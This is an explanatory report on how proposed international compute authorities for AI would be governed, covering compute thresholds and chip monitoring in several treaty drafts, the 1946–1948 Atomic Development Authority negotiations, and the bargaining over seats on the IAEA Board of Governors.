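# Governing bodies and voting rules in proposed international compute authorities

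## What a compute authority is and who has proposed one

A compute authority is an international body that would own, license or monitor large stocks of AI chips. Compute is the processing power, supplied mainly by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI systems. No compute authority exists, but researchers and campaigners have drafted designs for several since 2023, mostly as part of plans to pause or restrict the most advanced AI. These designs most closely resemble two nuclear bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites around the world. The Atomic Development Authority, which the United States proposed in 1946, would have been an international owner and manager of dangerous atomic activities, but it was never created.

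Any such body would have to make decisions that some of its members dislike, such as refusing a training run, sending inspectors into a data centre, or lowering a limit that companies had planned around. Who makes these decisions, and by what vote, matters as much as where the limit is set, and the proposals have very different rules for this.

### Why control the chips

A modern AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, a very long list of numbers, to improve its output. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, so engineers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible institutions for governing AI, gives figures of about 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's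 GPT-2 and about 2 × 10²⁵ for its GPT-4, more than ten thousand times as much.

Computing power is usually measured in H100s, chips from the American company Nvidia that perform at most 990 trillion operations a second. Chips seldom run at their peak speed. At half of it, about 5,200 H100s would need three months to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's. At 2025 prices of some $500,000 for sixteen, the chips alone would cost about $160 million. The peak speed and the price both come from If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the first of two draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit.

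The main argument for controlling compute is that a stock of that size is hard to hide. Chips sit in one place and draw power, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, add that cloud computing companies already routinely track the size of the training runs they host. Chips also come from very few places. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, as MIRI's *Summary* of its second draft points out. Inspectors at a handful of factories could count new chips as they leave.

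Chips that already exist are harder to count. The second draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have intelligence and police agencies search for them using sales records, mandatory reporting, measurements of power consumption, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers.

Both MIRI drafts would require states to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. They would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and runs above 10²³ FLOP that further train an existing model. Sixteen H100s at full speed would need two years to reach the first limit, so the cluster rule makes that limit hard to break undetected. They would reach the second in about 73 days, so an authority would have to enforce it partly through other evidence, such as tip-offs.

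A deeper difficulty is that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a limit that is safe this year may be too loose in five years. Hausenloy and colleagues concede this and propose lowering the threshold over time. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have member states review the threshold at least once a year. Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, including research on decentralised training, which could let many small clusters do the work of a large one. All three proposals therefore need a body with the authority to change the limits after the treaty is in force, which makes that body's constitution important.

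### Organs, seats and votes

Most international bodies have the same basic structure. All member states sit in a plenary (the General Conference at the IAEA), which meets perhaps once a year. A smaller governing council (the IAEA's Board of Governors) takes most decisions between those meetings. A secretariat of permanent staff, led by a director-general, carries out decisions and inspections. MIRI's first draft follows this pattern closely, with a Conference of the Parties that adopts the budget, an Executive Council that approves contested inspections and a Technical Secretariat that does the daily work. Some bodies also have a tribunal for disputes between members.

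Council seats are either designated or elected. A state gets a designated seat for its capability or status. For example, a treaty might reserve one for each leading chip-producing state. The plenary elects states to the other seats, usually within regional quotas, so Kenya might compete with Ghana for an African seat.

Suppose a council of fifteen must vote on whether to send inspectors to a data centre. The quorum is the number of members who must be present for a vote to be valid. If it is ten, a meeting of nine cannot decide anything. A simple majority is more than half of the votes counted, which is eight if all fifteen vote. Many rules count only members present and voting, so if ten attend and three abstain, four votes to three is enough to send the inspectors. A qualified majority is any higher threshold. If it is two-thirds and all fifteen vote, the inspection needs ten votes, so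 six members can block it even if the other nine support it.

Under consensus, a decision passes if no member formally objects, even if some dislike it, and a single objection blocks it. A veto gives this blocking power only to particular members. If fourteen members vote for an inspection and one member with a veto votes against it, the inspection does not go ahead. Under weighted voting, members hold unequal numbers of votes, for instance in proportion to their investment. A state that paid 55 per cent of the costs and holds 55 per cent of the votes then wins every simple-majority vote by itself.

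The host state is the country where the body's headquarters, laboratory or data centres are located. Austria, for example, is the host state for the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. A host-state agreement is the treaty that sets out the body's immunities, access and security there, including whether local police may enter the building.

### The proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals for AI safety treaties made since 2023 and finds that their number is rising. Only some of these proposals would give an international body authority over compute.

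The 2023 MAGIC proposal, by Hausenloy and colleagues, is among the most drastic. It would confine advanced AI development to a single secure laboratory and impose a moratorium everywhere else. Governments would order cloud companies to stop any outside training run above a set size, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested limit. The proposal's stated purpose is to avoid existential risk, and it leaves political feasibility aside.

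The compute-cap treaty dates from the same year and shares an author with MAGIC. Andrea Miotti wrote it while at Conjecture, an AI company, but it is now often associated with ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti later led. Under the treaty, states would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹. They would only promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency later. The agency would verify compliance, study how to control very powerful systems, and adjust both thresholds. It could also lift the ban, given compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI safely.

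ControlAI's own plan, "A Narrow Path", followed in 2024. It has three phases. The first would set national and international rules to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. The second would create international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states, and the third would develop powerful AI under human control. A joint research unit, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), would do work that competing developers would not be allowed to do.

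Also in 2024, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*. A framework convention is a treaty of general principles to which states add detailed protocols later. One protocol would sort AI by risk. The lowest tier would face no international rules, and a higher tier would need licences. Very high-risk systems would be legal only in a joint international laboratory, and anything that poses an extreme risk to humanity would be banned until adequate safeguards exist. To carry this out, the text suggests the most complete set of bodies in any of these designs: a political council, a scientific commission, an agency, the laboratory and a mechanism for settling disputes.

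MIRI's first draft appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft would set up an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to enforce limits on training, chips and research. MIRI calls the draft illustrative and disclaims any expertise in international law. Two months later, Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a revised version. It keeps the aim and most of the numbers but centres on a coalition led by the United States and China, with a secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body (CTB).

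Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes an international project to develop AI jointly. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which states came to share ownership of a communications satellite system. The International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would, as its name suggests, control chips.

| Function | Bodies that would perform it | Example |
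|---|---|---|
| Monitor chips | ISIA; CTB; the agency foreseen in Miotti's treaty; IOCCR | Under both MIRI drafts, states declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, and inspectors check what the chips are doing |
| License training | ISIA; CTB; the licensing system in CIGI's *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* | A developer reports a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to ISIA before starting it, and ISIA may refuse |
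| Run a joint laboratory, in most designs the only permitted one | MAGIC; GUARD; CIGI's joint laboratory; Forethought's project | MAGIC alone may train models above a set amount of compute |

The three functions build on one another. Licensing has little effect if nobody can monitor the chips, and a monopoly on advanced training has even less if outsiders can train in secret. MAGIC would leave most of this policing to its member states, which would enforce the moratorium at home and verify each other's enforcement. Running the laboratory also means deciding what to build, whom to hire, and who receives the results, which an inspectorate never has to do. A council that can competently approve inspections may be quite unsuited to making these decisions.

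MIRI's proposed thresholds would forbid what the leading companies already do. By MIRI's count, about thirty models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, which is ten times the proposed ceiling. The authority would have to enforce this ban from the start, which is harder than supervising future growth and would require the support of those companies' governments.

### Official diplomacy in late 2026

By late November 2026, governments had three official channels for discussing AI risk together: a scientific panel and a dialogue at the United Nations, and a dialogue between the United States and China. None of the three has powers over compute.

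The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on 1 July. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report assesses AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, which should give member states a shared base of evidence. The panel advises but does not license or inspect. Days later, governments, companies, academics and civil society met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which lasted two days according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

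At a special summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went a little further. He appealed to member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Such oversight might one day involve chips. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the organisers did not intend to negotiate formal rules, as Goldberg explained before the summit in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*.

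When compute did come up in Bridgetown, the participants wanted more of it. They proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the type of chip most used for AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such a pool would be an international stock of chips that somebody would have to govern, but its purpose would be to widen access. For many poorer states the problem is a shortage of chips, so an authority that mainly restricted chips would have to offer those states something in return.

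Communication between the US and Chinese governments matters most for MIRI's second draft, which puts them at its centre. In September 2026 they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a line of communication for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official accounts, in which the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general, and the Chinese State Council calls it AI. On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

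Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and he also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Trump called minimal safeguards a positive thing, but when reporters asked what they would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

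MIRI thinks states would adopt its draft in stages. The two countries would first track chips at home and share limited information, then open secure channels between senior officials and notify each other of large training runs, and only after that negotiate verifiable limits. The incident line belongs to the second stage. Verifiable limits would require an agreement about chips, which the two governments are quarrelling over.

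## The governing body designed for atomic energy in 1946

The United States and the Soviet Union once tried to agree on an international owner for a dangerous technology. From 1946 to 1948, their diplomats discussed the Atomic Development Authority, which would have controlled the world's uranium, run the plants that made bomb material, and licensed the atomic work left to national governments. They worked out the Authority's powers in great detail but barely worked out how it would be governed.

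Accounts of the episode often treat three separate bodies as one. The UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) conducted the negotiations. The proposed Authority would have managed mines and plants, but the negotiators never agreed to create it. The Security Council, the UN organ responsible for peace and security, received the Commission's reports and was the only one of the three in which the great powers had a veto.

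| Body | Task | Members | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNAEC | Negotiated a plan for control, 1946–1949 | The states on the Security Council, plus Canada | By majority, with no veto |
| Atomic Development Authority | Would have owned, managed, licensed and inspected atomic activities | Never settled | No veto; otherwise never settled |
| Security Council | Gave the UNAEC its directives and could order action against states | Five permanent and six elected members | Seven votes of eleven, with a veto for each permanent member on matters of substance |

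The proposed bodies had confusingly similar names. The Americans called theirs an Authority, and the majority on the UNAEC later used the name "international control agency" for a body with much the same powers. The Soviet Union's "international control commission" was a rival proposal for a much weaker body.

### The consultants' report of March 1946

The design began with the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired the committee responsible for it, and a board of five consultants under David Lilienthal wrote most of it. Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation that built dams and sold electricity and was a little like the body he was designing. The State Department published the report as a basis for discussion, not as a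 statement of policy.

The consultants had concluded that inspection alone could not keep states from making bombs. Their Authority would therefore do all the intrinsically dangerous work itself: handling uranium and thorium ores, producing bomb material and studying explosives. Governments and companies could do everything else, some of it under licence. The consultants cared less about the Authority's legal form. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepted a UN commission, an international corporation or an authority, as long as the body could own property, mine, manufacture, do research, license, inspect and sell. It would be a subsidiary agency of the UN with its own charter, a treaty that member states would ratify.

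The Acheson-Lilienthal Report is more definite about staffing. It calls for administrators, geologists, engineers, physicists and chemists from many countries, and gives much weight to national and geographical balance. It also argues that able scientists would join an organisation that did research and built plants, but that far fewer would join one with only police duties. This is one of its reasons for combining the laboratory with the inspectorate. An inspectorate for AI chips would have the same difficulty recruiting, since it would compete for engineers with the companies it inspected.

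The consultants proposed that a UN organ, "perhaps the Security Council itself", oversee the Authority much as committees of the US Congress approve a department's spending and investigate its conduct. The overseer would not approve each licence. The Security Council was poorly suited to this role, because if it had had to approve the Authority's budget under its ordinary voting rule, any one of its five permanent members could have blocked the money. The consultants left the connection between the two bodies for others to work out.

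The consultants also saw that someone would have to assign each decision to a level of authority. National governments would have to approve some matters, a UN organ such as the Security Council could approve others, and the Authority's own administrators could settle the rest. Their main example was the boundary between dangerous and safe activities, which would keep moving as knowledge advanced. If physicists found a way to make bomb material in a type of reactor that the charter had classed as safe, someone would have to reclassify every such reactor in the world, including those already running under national control. The consultants listed changes to this boundary among the difficult problems for the charter, but did not say which level should decide them. A compute authority would also need to settle who decides each time better algorithms made an old limit too loose.

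The handover from American to international control raised a similar question. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it would have given up its plants, stockpiles and secrets in stages. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* suggests that the Authority might have to certify that it had satisfactory control of raw materials before it took on some of its other functions. That certificate could have determined when the Americans began to lose their lead. Washington and Moscow would both have cared a great deal about who signed it, but the report does not say which organ would.

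They also did not describe a council, a director or a voting rule. They thought these questions should wait until other countries had joined the discussion, since a plan written by one government alone would carry little weight. They may also have felt less need for a voting rule because they expected security to come from spreading the plants among rival countries, so that no state could gain much by seizing those on its own soil.

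### Baruch's speech of June 1946

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan to the UNAEC on 14 June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of what the consultants had proposed. It ends with fourteen numbered measures on subjects including raw materials, production plants, explosives, inspection and the release of secrets. Only the eleventh, a single sentence, is about the people who would run the Authority. In it, Baruch asked for recruitment by proven competence and "so far as possible on an international basis".

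The consultants had thought international recruitment essential, whereas Baruch put competence first and qualified the commitment to recruiting internationally. Nearly everyone with proven competence in building reactors or separating uranium in 1946 had gained it in the American, British and Canadian wartime projects. Under Baruch's rule, the first senior staff would probably have come from those three countries, regardless of which states sat on a council above them.

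Baruch was much more definite about the Authority's powers. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and it would license and inspect the others. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, because Baruch believed only the best-informed body in the field could recognise misuse. National atomic agencies would be subordinate to it as far as its work required. He also wanted severe penalties for five offences, including running a dangerous project without a licence from the Authority or in breach of one. A government could therefore have committed an international crime by running a project that the Authority had refused to license. The fourteen measures include no rule for how the Authority would vote on a licence, and no council to hold the vote.

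Baruch discussed only one voting rule at length, the Security Council veto. He insisted that no permanent member should be able to veto the punishment of a state that broke the agreement. The Soviet Union replied that only the Council, with its veto intact, could punish violators. The United States and the Soviet Union never resolved the dispute.

### What the UNAEC worked out

The General Assembly had created the UNAEC on 24 January 1946. According to *Atomic Energy Commission* (1947), a summary from the time, each state on the Security Council had one seat, and so did Canada. The twelve members in 1946 were the Council's five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States), its six non-permanent members (Australia, Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, the Netherlands and Poland), and Canada, which had taken part in the wartime atomic project. The UNAEC had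 no veto, but it took its directives from the Security Council, which did have one and also approved the UNAEC's rules of procedure.

On 30 December 1946 the UNAEC adopted its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority recommended that the great powers' veto should have no bearing on the agency's work and that no government should be able to obstruct control or inspection. This ruled out a veto but left other voting rules open, such as a simple majority, a two-thirds majority, or votes weighted by each state's stock of uranium.

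The UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Index to the Three Reports of the Commission* (1949) is the best guide to the details. Compiled by UN staff, it lists where each subject appears in more than 470 pages of reports and annexes. Under the American proposal, it lists one page of the first report for the "composition, organization and location" of the Authority. Financing, prices, quotas and the review of decisions also appear on that page, so it is most likely a list of headings for a future charter. The index lists one other page on how to elect the Authority, but 23 pages on its relations with the Security Council and other UN organs.

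The second report followed in September 1947. Most of its substance is in thirty pages of specific proposals on research, mining, refining, nuclear fuel and inspection, which cover even visas for inspectors and compensation for any damage the inspectors caused. The delegates seem to have considered the staff's loyalty too, since the page about inspectors cites Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. But the report mentions the agency's "organizational structure" only once, in the list of subjects on which the delegates planned to make proposals.

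Voting comes up more often, though mostly in the record of an argument over Soviet amendments. Canada and Brazil each submitted a draft on the agency's voting procedure, while France and Poland proposed changes to a Soviet draft resolution on the veto. According to the index, these pages also deal with the agency's day-to-day decisions. The delegates were apparently disputing whether the veto could apply to the agency's daily work, a question they could settle without deciding which states would vote.

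In May 1948 the *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1948) declared an impasse and stated that the delegates could not prepare a draft treaty. The index lists one page of this report for the agency's organisation, and the same page covers its financing, enforcement and the stages of transition. The delegates seem never to have finished these subjects. The report also has a six-page summary of the majority's plan, with a reference for the agency's staff but none for the composition of a council.

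The index shows where a subject comes up but not what anyone decided about it, so a delegate may have sketched a council in a passage indexed under another heading. But the indexers recorded even the inspectors' visas and are unlikely to have missed an agreed list of seats, so the majority almost certainly never produced one.

The Soviet Union's proposals of 11 June 1947 would have filled the control commission with the states that already belonged to the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC). This choice is surprising because the Soviet Union regularly lost votes among those states. The UNAEC's index has a separate entry for the control commission's composition.

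### The Soviet objection to majority control

In March 1947, Soviet representative Andrei Gromyko objected that the control body's majority might take one-sided decisions and that the Soviet Union could not rely on that majority's goodwill, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a New Zealand newspaper report. He also refused to let such a body interfere in a state's economic life. According to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he described the plan as an international trust under United States control, with American monopolies giving the orders. Andrei Vyshinsky, who spoke for the Soviet Union in the General Assembly that autumn, said the Americans would dominate the trust through a voting majority they could always count on.

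The vote counts support his claim. With twelve members, a simple majority is seven and a two-thirds majority is eight. The American plan received ten votes in December 1946. To block a decision that required two-thirds, the Soviet Union would have needed five votes, and it had only its own and Poland's. Electing the members would not have helped it much. The Soviet Union and the states that usually voted with it held about six of the General Assembly's 55 seats at the end of 1946, so they would have held one seat, or perhaps two, on a twelve-member council with the same proportions.

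The split in the first vote recurred in later ones. The Soviet Union voted against the second report and Poland abstained, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *United Nations Atomic Energy News* (1947), which leaves ten members in favour. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution on the reports. Canada then proposed only to send them to the General Assembly, and the proposal passed by nine votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Ukraine abstaining, according to a note in the US State Department's diplomatic records. The minority was still two, although all six elected seats on the Security Council had changed hands since December 1946.

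The other states would not necessarily have voted as Washington wished on everything. They agreed with the United States on the general plan, at least some of them probably on its merits. Syria was among the nine in June 1948, when it bitterly opposed American policy on Palestine. An operating agency would also have had to vote on prices and quotas, where interests differed. Belgium, a member from 1947, ruled the Congo and its rich uranium mine, and would have wanted a higher price than the United States, its main customer.

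Gromyko told the UN Security Council that most of the UNAEC had once accepted a Soviet proposal to destroy existing atomic weapons and use their nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes, but had then yielded to American pressure. If he was right, the majority could side with Moscow on a question of substance, but only briefly. He was not a neutral witness, and the United States would have described the reversal differently.

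The Western governments answered mainly that control could not work if the state under inspection could stop it. They also relied on limits in the treaty. Under the second report's proposals, inspectors would have needed a warrant or a government's special consent to search some private or restricted places, and the International Court of Justice was one of the bodies that might issue warrants. This was a reasonable reply to the fear of arbitrary searches. It did less to reassure a government that feared unfavourable decisions about its mines and power plants, because the agency would have owned or managed these with considerable discretion. A list of seats and a voting threshold could have met that fear, but the Western delegates did not have either to propose.

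The Soviet government was willing to accept majority voting on some decisions. Gromyko conceded in 1946 that the rules of the control and inspection bodies should allow decisions "by majority in appropriate cases", according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a collection of reporting from that year. The Soviet plan of 1947 helps to explain this concession. Its control commission would have inspected plants and investigated suspected violations, but it would not have owned or managed anything, and much of its other work would have been making recommendations to governments and to the Security Council. A state can accept being outvoted ten to two on a recommendation much more easily than on who runs its power stations. Moscow's tolerance for majority rule thus depended on how much power the majority would have, and the American plan would have given the majority a great deal.

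A higher threshold would not have solved the problem easily. Protecting a minority of two in a council of twelve would have required an eleven-vote rule. But then any two members could have stopped an inspection, so a government secretly building bombs would have needed the support of only one other member. Any rule that protected the Soviet Union from the American majority would also have made a violator safer from inspection. The negotiators might have reduced this problem by setting different thresholds for different decisions, such as a low one for inspections and a high one for quotas. That would have required a list of the agency's decisions and a council to make them, and the negotiations never reached that stage.

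Better voting rules might not have rescued the talks. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed them closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. The Soviet objection to majority control may have been partly a pretext, but it was sound given the vote count, and a government that sincerely wanted an agreement could have raised it too.

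### What was specified and what was left blank

The UNAEC stopped work in 1949 and the General Assembly dissolved it in 1952, so the Atomic Development Authority never had a charter. The IAEA followed in 1957, but negotiators designed its Board of Governors separately. Writers who cite the Authority as a model for governing AI are referring to a set of plans at different stages of completion.

Those plans describe in detail what the body would own, what it would license and how its inspectors would enter a country. They are fairly clear that the staff should come from many nations, that the agency should rest on its own treaty, and that the great powers should have no veto over its work. But the American and majority plans have no agreed number of council seats, no method of filling them and no voting threshold. They also do not settle who would appoint the director, which decisions the staff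 could take alone, who would redraw the line between dangerous and safe work, or who would certify that one stage had ended and the next could begin. Designers of a compute authority can use the 1946 plans as a model for its powers, but will have to write the rules for governing it themselves.

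## Who would sit on the council

The negotiators of 1946 never agreed on a list of council seats. The founders of the IAEA agreed on one ten years later, and its member states have argued over it ever since. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), traces that argument through the agency's archives. The record is useful for AI because states would claim seats on a compute authority for much the same reasons they claimed seats on the IAEA's Board of Governors: they lead in the technology, supply its materials, or would be subject to the rules.

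### How the IAEA fills its 35 seats

The IAEA's Board has 13 designated seats and 22 elected ones. Each year the outgoing Board fills the designated seats. It first picks the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, divides the world into eight areas: North America, Latin America, Western Europe, Eastern Europe, Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, South East Asia and the Pacific, and the Far East. If an area has none of the ten, the Board adds the most advanced state there. This adds three states, for a total of 13.

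The Board of 1973 is an example, although the first step then covered nine states instead of ten. Its designated members were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union, Japan, India, Brazil, South Africa and Australia. The IAEA did not say who qualified at which step, but the first nine on this list cover five areas, and Brazil, South Africa and Australia cover the other three. A state far behind the world's leaders could therefore get a designated seat if it led its own area.

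The General Conference elects the remaining 22 members. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and the two Pacific areas one each. Two more seats rotate, one among the three Asian and Pacific areas, and the other among Africa, the Middle East and South Asia, and South East Asia and the Pacific. North America has no elected seats, since the United States and Canada both have designated seats. Elected members serve two years and cannot stand again immediately. In practice, the states in each area decide among themselves whose turn it is.

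Designated and elected seats differ most in how long a state keeps them. The Board renews its designations every year, but the leading states almost always stay on, and in 1969 the United States referred to "11 de facto permanent members". Elected seats rotate, and in 1977 Pakistan calculated that states in Africa or in the Middle East and South Asia waited more than nine years on average for their next turn, while states elsewhere waited less than six.

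### How the states bargained over the Board

In August 1955 the United States circulated a draft that proposed a governing body with sixteen seats. Five were for the most important contributors of technical assistance and nuclear material, five for other leading producers and contributors, and only six for states elected by the General Conference. Israel commented that no other major international organisation chose its governing body by such a tortuous method. Burma feared that a few countries would have a monopoly, and Egypt thought that any state claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it.

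Twelve states revised the draft in Washington in 1956. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the Board, the atomic age would produce a colonial situation as bad as any before it. Belgium, then a leading uranium supplier, argued that producers were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without them. The compromise was a Board of 23 seats. Ten went to the most advanced states, five of them world leaders and five the leaders of other areas. Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal took turns in two seats for producers, a supplier of technical assistance got one, and the General Conference elected ten. The division of the world into eight areas came largely from India.

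When 86 states met in New York that autumn to adopt the Statute, the twelve defended this "delicate balance" against every amendment. One amendment would have guaranteed two elected seats to Africa and the Middle East, which then formed a single area. It failed. South Africa later said that the vote was tied, and that the twelve had reached an unwritten understanding to the same effect, under which Africa and the Middle East would get one of the three elected seats that belonged to no area and Latin America would get the other two. But at the first election, in 1957, Morocco ran for one of those three seats and lost, and they went to Guatemala, Peru and Turkey.

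In 1961 the General Conference approved an amendment that added two elected seats and guaranteed three seats for Africa and the Middle East in the Statute. At the same session it again failed to elect an African state. As a stopgap, the United Kingdom suggested that two African states attend Board meetings without a vote. Ghana and Tunisia did so from 1962, although a few Board members called this second-class membership. The amendment came into force in February 1963, and that autumn Congo, Iran and Morocco held the three guaranteed seats. The written quota secured seats that the gentlemen's agreement had not, so a compute treaty that promised only "equitable" representation might well leave the same regions underrepresented at its first election.

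A larger change followed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which obliged states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. The Board's decisions now mattered much more to these states, and at a conference they asked for a broader membership. By February 1970 the committee reviewing the Board had eight rival proposals. The Board eventually sent five to the General Conference without recommending any. The Conference approved a version with strong Western support by 54 votes to nine, with 13 abstentions. This version expanded the Board to 34 members, abolished the special seats for uranium producers and suppliers of technical assistance, and made Africa a separate area.

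| Board | Designated seats | Elected seats | Total | Share of IAEA members on the Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 38% of 60 |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 33% of 75 |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 33% of 103 |
| 2025 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 19% of about 180 |
| If the 1999 amendment were in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 24% of about 180 |

The Board has added only one seat since 1973, for China. When the People's Republic joined the IAEA in 1984, the Board recommended another designated seat "unanimously and even without any discussion", and the General Conference agreed. The amendment only came into force in 1990, but China sat on the Board from 1984.

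States in Africa and in the Middle East and South Asia had by then been asking for more elected seats for seven years. Their case rested on their share of the membership. In 1977 Africa had 23 per cent of the IAEA's members (25 of 109) but only 15 per cent of the Board. The United States replied that technical advancement and financial contributions should count alongside geography. Niger's delegate thought it absurd that regions with some of the main uranium producers should lack a voice. The sponsors cut their request from five seats to two but still could not get it passed. The contrast with China suggests that a council makes room quickly for a powerful newcomer but slowly, if at all, for a large group of weaker states.

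### Why the 1999 enlargement is not in force

After two decades of consultations, the General Conference approved an amendment on 1 October 1999 that would add five designated and three elected seats, for a Board of 43. An ordinary amendment to the Statute needs a two-thirds vote in the General Conference and then formal acceptance by two-thirds of all member states. This one also requires the Board and the General Conference to each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member state to one of the eight areas.

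The amendment is far from meeting the first condition. According to Mayhew, 68 states had accepted it by July 2025, and it needed 120. The threshold is a share of the membership, so it rises as new states join. It was 96 in 2007 and has risen by about four every three years. Acceptances rose from 60 in 2017 to 68 in 2025, or one a year, so at these rates the shortfall will keep growing.

Governments have little reason to hurry, because a state with a designated seat already has what it wants, and any other state would gain only a slightly shorter wait for its next turn. Five of the eight new seats would go to technically advanced states, although the campaign for enlargement came mainly from developing countries. Some states now argue that the amendment no longer reflects the membership.

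The second condition may be even harder to meet. If all 35 Board members vote, 32 must approve the list to reach 90 per cent, so four could defeat it. In a General Conference with 180 states voting, 19 could. The threshold dates from a dispute over Israel, which belonged to no area. Arab states refused to have Israel in the Middle East and South Asia area before a comprehensive peace, and Slovenia, whose representative chaired the Board, proposed the 90 per cent rule in 1999 as part of a compromise. The compromise would also let an area block any later change to the list that affected it. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said that even having one would be too sensitive, and others said there were several.

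IAEA member states that belong to no area cannot stand for election to the agency's Board. Diplomats call these states "arealess". There were still twelve in September 2026, and most had not accepted the amendment that would help them. The IAEA's secretariat does not assign states to areas, and no area is required to admit a state. Kazakhstan had been trying to join an area for more than thirty years when it nominated itself, just before the 2025 General Conference, for a Far East seat that the Philippines expected to fill. After hurried negotiations on the conference floor, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan if nobody objected before November. Kazakhstan later joined the group.

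### The councils in the AI designs

MIRI's first draft treaty (September 2025) gives ISIA a 15-member Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have designated seats. The Conference of the Parties, ISIA's plenary body, elects the other ten members for two-year terms, five each year, with "equitable geographic representation". The treaty leaves the regional shares to an annex.

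A third of this council's seats are designated, close to the IAEA Board's 37 per cent. But the council is less than half the Board's size, so smaller states would wait much longer for a seat. If 180 states joined, 175 of them would compete for five places a year, and each would wait 35 years on average. The same calculation for the IAEA, with 167 states competing for eleven places a year, gives about 15 years. Ten seats would also be hard to divide among eight areas, since only two would remain after each area received one. Fewer, larger regions would make this easier, but more states would compete within each one.

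The draft would avoid part of the IAEA's trouble with amendments. The regional shares are in an annex, which ISIA's Conference can revise if the council recommends it, so they could change without ratification by two-thirds of the parties. But the states already on the council would have to recommend the change. The number of seats is in the treaty itself, so changing it would presumably require an amendment. Someone would also have to decide which region each state belongs to, including Israel and, if it could join, Taiwan.

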